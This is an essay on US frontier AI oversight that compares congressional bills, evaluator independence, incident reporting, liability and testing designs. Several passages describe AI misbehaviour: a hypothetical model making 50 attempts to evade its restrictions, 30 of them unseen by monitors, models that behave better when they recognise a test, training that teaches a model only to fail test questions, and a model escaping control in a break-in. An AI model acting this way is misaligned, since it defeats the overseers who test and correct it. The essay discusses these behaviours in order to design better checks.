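Some AI harms, such as fraud and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, happen often enough to measure. There are no engineered pandemics to measure, so people have to rely on tests and near misses. These tests lack a common unit. Two engineers who sample the same chimney a week apart should get similar numbers because they use the same equipment and procedure, but teams testing whether a model can help make a pathogen have no shared procedure. If a repeat test disagrees with the first, the difference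 doesn't prove that either team was dishonest, and it would be unfair to dock an auditor's pay for it.

Near misses are more promising. The Hugging Face hack was the AI equivalent of United's narrow escape, since several companies were running similar agents and could have learned from it. Yet California's law did not require a report, and no AI programme offers the leniency that pilots get for reporting mistakes to NASA. A company that confidentially tells the state about a failure still gives the attorney general a reason to investigate it. Leniency would be riskier with AI than with flying, though, because a company that releases a dangerous model may suffer little of the harm, while pilots are usually aboard the planes they endanger.

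The most obvious gap in AI oversight is the lack of independent checkers. An air accident investigator has a legal right to the flight recorders, while METR and Redwood Research could examine OpenAI's systems only on terms the company set. Illinois requires outside audits but leaves each developer to hire its own auditor. Proposals for independent AI evaluators are meant to fill this gap, which may be the easiest to close because a government can pay evaluators and give them access before anyone settles how best to test a model.

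California punishes false statements about catastrophic risk. Gujarat also had penalties for false reports before the experiment, but they achieved little because nobody repeated the measurements. Because there are few frontier developers, repeating a sample of their audits could miss every bad release, but a government could afford to repeat a short version of them all. Suppose five companies each release six models a year, and each release has a 10% chance of a serious problem that its auditors hide. Repeating 20% of the audits, as in Gujarat, would cover six releases and have a 47% chance of including at least one bad one. Repeating all 30 would raise that chance to 96%. Whether the testers would then recognise the problem depends on the quality of the tests.

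## Oversight designs for AI that reward results

The Gujarat experiment kept the legal limits on pollution but changed what auditors were paid for. A government can apply the same idea to AI by giving the people who check models, or the companies that build them, a reason to want accurate findings and fewer accidents. The table compares six ways to do this.

| Design | What it rewards | Who judges success | How it could turn into show |
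|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators whom the developer neither picks nor pays | Accurate findings | Whoever repeats the tests | Nobody funds the repeat tests |
| Regulator with its own budget and fixed terms | Slow work that voters don't see | Legislators and courts | Staff rely on the firms for knowledge and later jobs |
| Incident reports with independent investigation | Admitting failures early | An investigator with no rules to defend | Narrow definitions, or reports that nobody reads |
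| Liability and compulsory insurance | Avoiding harm that victims can prove | Courts and insurers | Caps and exemptions |
| Thresholds set in advance | Preparing safeguards early | Whoever measures the model | Developers stay just below the line |
| Licensed private verifiers that compete | Quick, cheap checks, and good ones if the licensor insists | The licensor | Verifiers compete to be lenient |

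### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in early December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing a longer discussion draft. According to Capitol Releases, it would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, submit to outside audits, and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a defence of the July version, explains that this version would have overridden new state laws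 on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock had called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet but harmful on balance, because it overrode state laws so broadly. Trahan's revised bill lets stronger state laws stand, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verification organisations would do the checks. Schiff had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside the companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

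The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would take that idea further by making the monitors government employees. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would test models before anyone used them, even inside the company, and the models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models improve.

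| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government could stop one | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Private verification organisations | Block it, though no binding federal safety standards apply | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Refuse approval | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary blocks it | Stronger ones survive |
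| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators whom the developer may pay | The Commerce Department persuades a federal court | Overrides some |

In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked for, at minimum, binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The SAFE draft comes closest to meeting all three terms, while the FRONTIER Act does not meet the first.

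The SAFE draft's main weakness is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If five companies each released six models a year, 45 models would come out in those 18 months.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

A developer that can choose its evaluator can weaken oversight even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a new model has a dangerous flaw, and each of five evaluators has an 80% chance of spotting it. The developer asks all five for a preliminary opinion and hires the one with the fewest concerns. If their mistakes are independent, the flaw is reported only when all five spot it, which happens 33% of the time (0.8^5). If a regulator picks one of the five at random, the chance is 80%.

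Banning fees that depend on the result does not solve this, because the developer still decides whom to hire next year. If a damaging report cut an evaluator's chance of renewing a $10 million contract from 90% to 50%, reporting honestly would cost the evaluator an expected $4 million, even though it would keep this year's whole fee.

Supporters think private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than a government can. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world outcomes (Capitol Releases). Competition improves a service when the customer wants it done well, but an AI developer may prefer a quick and cheap audit. Before 2008, banks paid for the ratings on the mortgage bonds they sold, and the rating agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later collapsed.

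The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required verifiers to hold licences, so the government could remove the worst ones. Developers could still choose among the rest unless the regulator assigned verifiers. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that audits under the bill's June predecessor could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The concern is fair, but any competent evaluator poses the same risk, including one the developer chooses.

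The government could also do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, suggests that with only about five frontier developers, this might be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry. It would also place officials inside the firms, where they could learn about the systems, which partly answers Dickinson's worry that only the firms understand them. But evaluators who spend years in one company's offices may come to share its outlook. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power reactors, limits how long each may stay at one site.

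Evaluators that take no money from AI companies can still have personal ties to them. METR, the research group that helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, says it takes no funding from frontier developers. Yet *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR says Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Researchers reply that their field has always been small, and that former employees of these companies are well suited to evaluating models. Contractors such as Booz Allen have fewer of these ties, but they depend on clients for their income.

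### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft would allow the government to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the findings.

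Safety advocates attacked nearly every part of this. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price, a clear case of the shopping problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order does to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention weighing the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the bill would probably make dangerous models harder to restrict than under existing law, because it would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending them on grounds of catastrophic risk.

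The word "imminent" would also cause trouble. Suppose testers think a model has a 5% chance of helping someone kill 2,000 people within two years. That is an expected 100 deaths, twice the draft's threshold, but a judge could reasonably decide that a 5% chance spread over two years is not imminent.

Hashim also criticises the draft for never letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or models. Because the draft would also override state frontier laws, only Congress could make the rules stricter. He does think its provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that automate AI research are better than those in the July FRONTIER Act.

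An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the policies in the company's draft AI safety bill were "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After criticism of the draft, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

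The company had good reason to want a judge involved, because four months earlier the Commerce Department had forced two of its models off the market without publishing an explanation. But a bill can protect a developer from arbitrary orders without making urgent ones so hard to obtain. For example, it could let the department suspend a model for 14 days on its own authority and require a court to approve anything longer. The SAFE outline promises both emergency authority and due process, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

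In November Anthropic's chief executive returned to the subject with a list of principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. If he is right, the most serious flaw in his company's draft was the weak power it gave to block models.

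### What an evaluator should publish

Suppose a developer reports that its newest model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An outside evaluator with access to non-public logs agrees, but mainly because the model is not yet capable enough to do much harm. The logs also show 50 attempts by the model to get around its restrictions, only 20 of which the company's monitoring detected.

An evaluator asked only whether the risk was low would answer yes, and nobody outside would hear about the other 30. If a model is judged safe because its abilities are limited, that judgment no longer holds when the next model is more capable, even if the safeguards stay the same. If the law required evaluators to publish their reasons as well as their verdict, regulators would know when to look again.

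An evaluator invited by a developer cannot make the developer improve monitoring or delay a release, and a developer that dislikes one review can decline the next. All three federal proposals would make outside checks compulsory.

### Measuring safety without disasters

The most basic objection to rewarding results is that the results of preventing rare disasters aren't visible. A voter might need centuries without a disaster to be fairly sure that a protective measure works. Freedman's verifiers could be held accountable for outcomes such as fraud, which happens every week, but no verifier will have a track record on engineered pandemics.

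Regulators can instead test how well evaluators find faults. The inspectors who smuggled fake bombs through airports did this with security screeners. An AI regulator could prepare 20 models, each with a hidden fault, such as a willingness to help with a dangerous task when the user phrases the request in a certain way. Each evaluator would examine all 20 without knowing what to look for, and would need to find at least 16 of the faults to keep its licence. An evaluator that finds 90% of such faults would pass about 96% of the time, while one that finds 60% would pass about 5% of the time.

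Planting known faults for evaluators to find takes only weeks and gives them a reason to be thorough. It would also let a government pay for accuracy without repeating every audit, which is difficult when two honest teams can disagree. However, real dangers may not resemble planted ones, so an evaluator could become very good at finding the kind of fault the regulator usually plants and still miss a real danger.

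Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Gujarat's auditors reported most factories just below the legal limit, and an AI developer could likewise train a model until it scores 49 on a test with a limit of 50. The model would be no safer if the training taught it only to fail those questions. A model that recognises a test might also behave better during the test than it does with customers.

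Keeping the questions secret helps, but it stops outsiders from checking whether the test is any good, which is one of the complaints about the White House's classified review. School examiners balance the two by keeping each paper secret until pupils have taken it, then publishing it and writing another. A regulator could retire and publish its tests every six months. That would take a permanent staff of test writers, and legislators would get little credit for funding them.

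### Thresholds set in advance

When an official has to decide whether to restrict a particular model, the developer has a launch date to meet and lobbyists to press its case, while the public usually doesn't know a decision is pending. If the law sets a threshold instead, the duty applies to any model that crosses it without a new announcement or vote, and a company that wants to escape the duty has to persuade legislators to change the law. Companies sometimes succeed, but the attempt is easier to see than an official's decision to do nothing.

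Thresholds also suit a technology that develops faster than legislation. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* rightly calls the seven weeks between the discussion draft and the FRONTIER Act fast for Congress, but more than four months later the bill has not passed. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad rules and acting late may leave people exposed. A threshold lets legislators agree in advance on a response that takes effect only if the danger materialises.

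A White House official told Curi that if companies think the situation is dire, they have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". But each company may decide against throttling because it expects its rivals to carry on. A threshold that applies to all companies removes that excuse, much as the binding safety floors do in Laufer and colleagues' model.

The hard part is choosing what to measure. The FRONTIER Act places duties on developers that spend heavily on AI research and development, which its sponsors say spares smaller innovators from red tape (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Spending and computing power are easy to count but only loosely related to danger. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halves each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three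 years, well below California's threshold.

A threshold based on tests of what a model can do follows the danger more closely, but its reliability depends on who runs the tests, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. It is probably best to use both kinds of threshold. Spending or computing power would determine which companies must submit to testing, and the results of tests run by testers the companies did not choose would determine which safeguards they need. The SAFE draft's power to cap the growth of capabilities would also need such tests, since nobody can enforce a cap without measuring capabilities.

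### Reporting and investigating incidents

Regulators can learn from incident reports about failures that nobody thought to test for, but the reports quickly lose their value if anyone treats the number of them as a score. Suppose two companies each have 40 serious incidents a year. One monitors its models well and reports the 30 it notices, while the other notices and reports only four. A newspaper that ranked them by reported incidents would make the second company look safer, which would give the first a reason to monitor its models less closely.

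An investigator could tell the companies apart by checking a random sample of each one's logs, which would reveal many incidents that the second company had missed. It could then penalise companies for failing to notice or report incidents, and treat prompt reports leniently, as aviation does with pilots. The design can also fail because of how it defines its terms, as SB 53 did with the Hugging Face hack.

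In September, after identifying six more incidents, OpenAI published a voluntary plan for reporting such incidents that would bring in outside auditors for complex cases. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told Curi that such steps were good but insufficient because they depend on companies' goodwill.

The FRONTIER Act would make reporting compulsory, but the reports would go to an official in the same department that oversees the verifiers. If a verifier passed a model that later caused serious harm, that department would be investigating its own system. US air accident investigators avoid this conflict by working for a separate board. Congress could copy this cheaply, since a board for five companies would need far fewer people than one for the whole aviation industry.

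### Liability and insurance

Liability rewards results more directly than any inspection, because a developer that prevents harm saves the money it would have paid to victims. It also covers harms that regulators did not anticipate. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would include a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September included a general duty of care for AI companies but would also have overridden state AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology says that liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, gives a developer's other duties consequences, but that liability is the hardest piece to turn into a workable legal standard.

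Compulsory insurance gives developers some of the reward for safety earlier. If a developer's premium falls when its safeguards improve, it saves money every year, and the insurer has a reason to send its own inspectors. This should work reasonably well for moderate losses, but it works badly for the largest ones because no insurer will cover them in full.

In the $9 example, the strict rule cost five firms $1 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose the law also requires each firm to carry $20 billion of insurance, and that a single firm would cause the disaster. The safeguards then reduce the insurers' expected payout by 0.1% of $20 billion, or $20 million a year. Even if insurers passed on all of this saving in lower premiums, the firms would get back only 2% of what the safeguards cost them.

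In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. If one escape in every 1,000 like the Hugging Face hack ended in a $3 trillion disaster, each ordinary escape would cost the developer an extra $3 billion. Developers would then fear near misses almost as much as they should. But a judge or jury would have to estimate the one-in-1,000 chance, and experts could honestly differ by a factor of a hundred.

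Liability rules can also become largely symbolic. US nuclear operators have had to carry insurance since the 1950s, but the same law limits what they owe after an accident. An AI industry that accepts compulsory insurance may ask for a similar cap, and officials could announce the insurance while voters hear little about the cap.

### Independence and democratic control

Checkers who are protected from developers also need protection from politicians, who may cut an inconvenient agency's budget or replace its head. CAISI, the government's testing body, is easy to abolish because a commerce secretary created it and no statute protects it. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The June discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year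 from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

If each employee costs $400,000 a year including equipment, that money would pay for 250 people. If CAISI had to match pay at leading AI companies, perhaps $2 million each, it could afford 50. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that a government testing requirement can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with releases. An understaffed regulator would have to rush its tests or delay every launch, and delays would give the industry a good argument for abolishing the agency.

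The Federal Reserve has the strongest protection of any US agency of this kind. Its governors serve terms of up to 14 years, and it pays its own costs, so Congress does not vote on its budget each year. An AI regulator could instead collect a levy from frontier developers. If they together earned $100 billion a year, 0.1% of their revenue would raise the $100 million. But fixed terms protect officials only if presidents respect them and courts enforce them. In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended. None of the three bills would give its regulator this kind of independence, since each puts it inside the Commerce Department.

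Voters cannot remove a regulator with a long fixed term, even if the regulator is too cautious, as Wilson thought the FDA was, or too friendly to the firms. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) finds that the case for letting unelected officials decide is strongest when voters know little about the right choice, when learning about it takes a lot of effort, and when results take a long time to appear. Severe AI risk meets all three conditions, but only on technical questions, such as whether a model can help make a pathogen. How much economic growth to give up for a lower chance of disaster is a question of values, which voters can answer as well as any expert.

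Legislators could vote on the thresholds and on what happens when a model crosses them, while an independent agency would only measure the models and publish its reasons. Officials would then have less freedom to exempt a favoured company, and others could check the agency's published reasons for mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that people should not have to accept what AI systems produce on "institutional faith", and they should not have to accept the agencies' assessments of those systems that way either.
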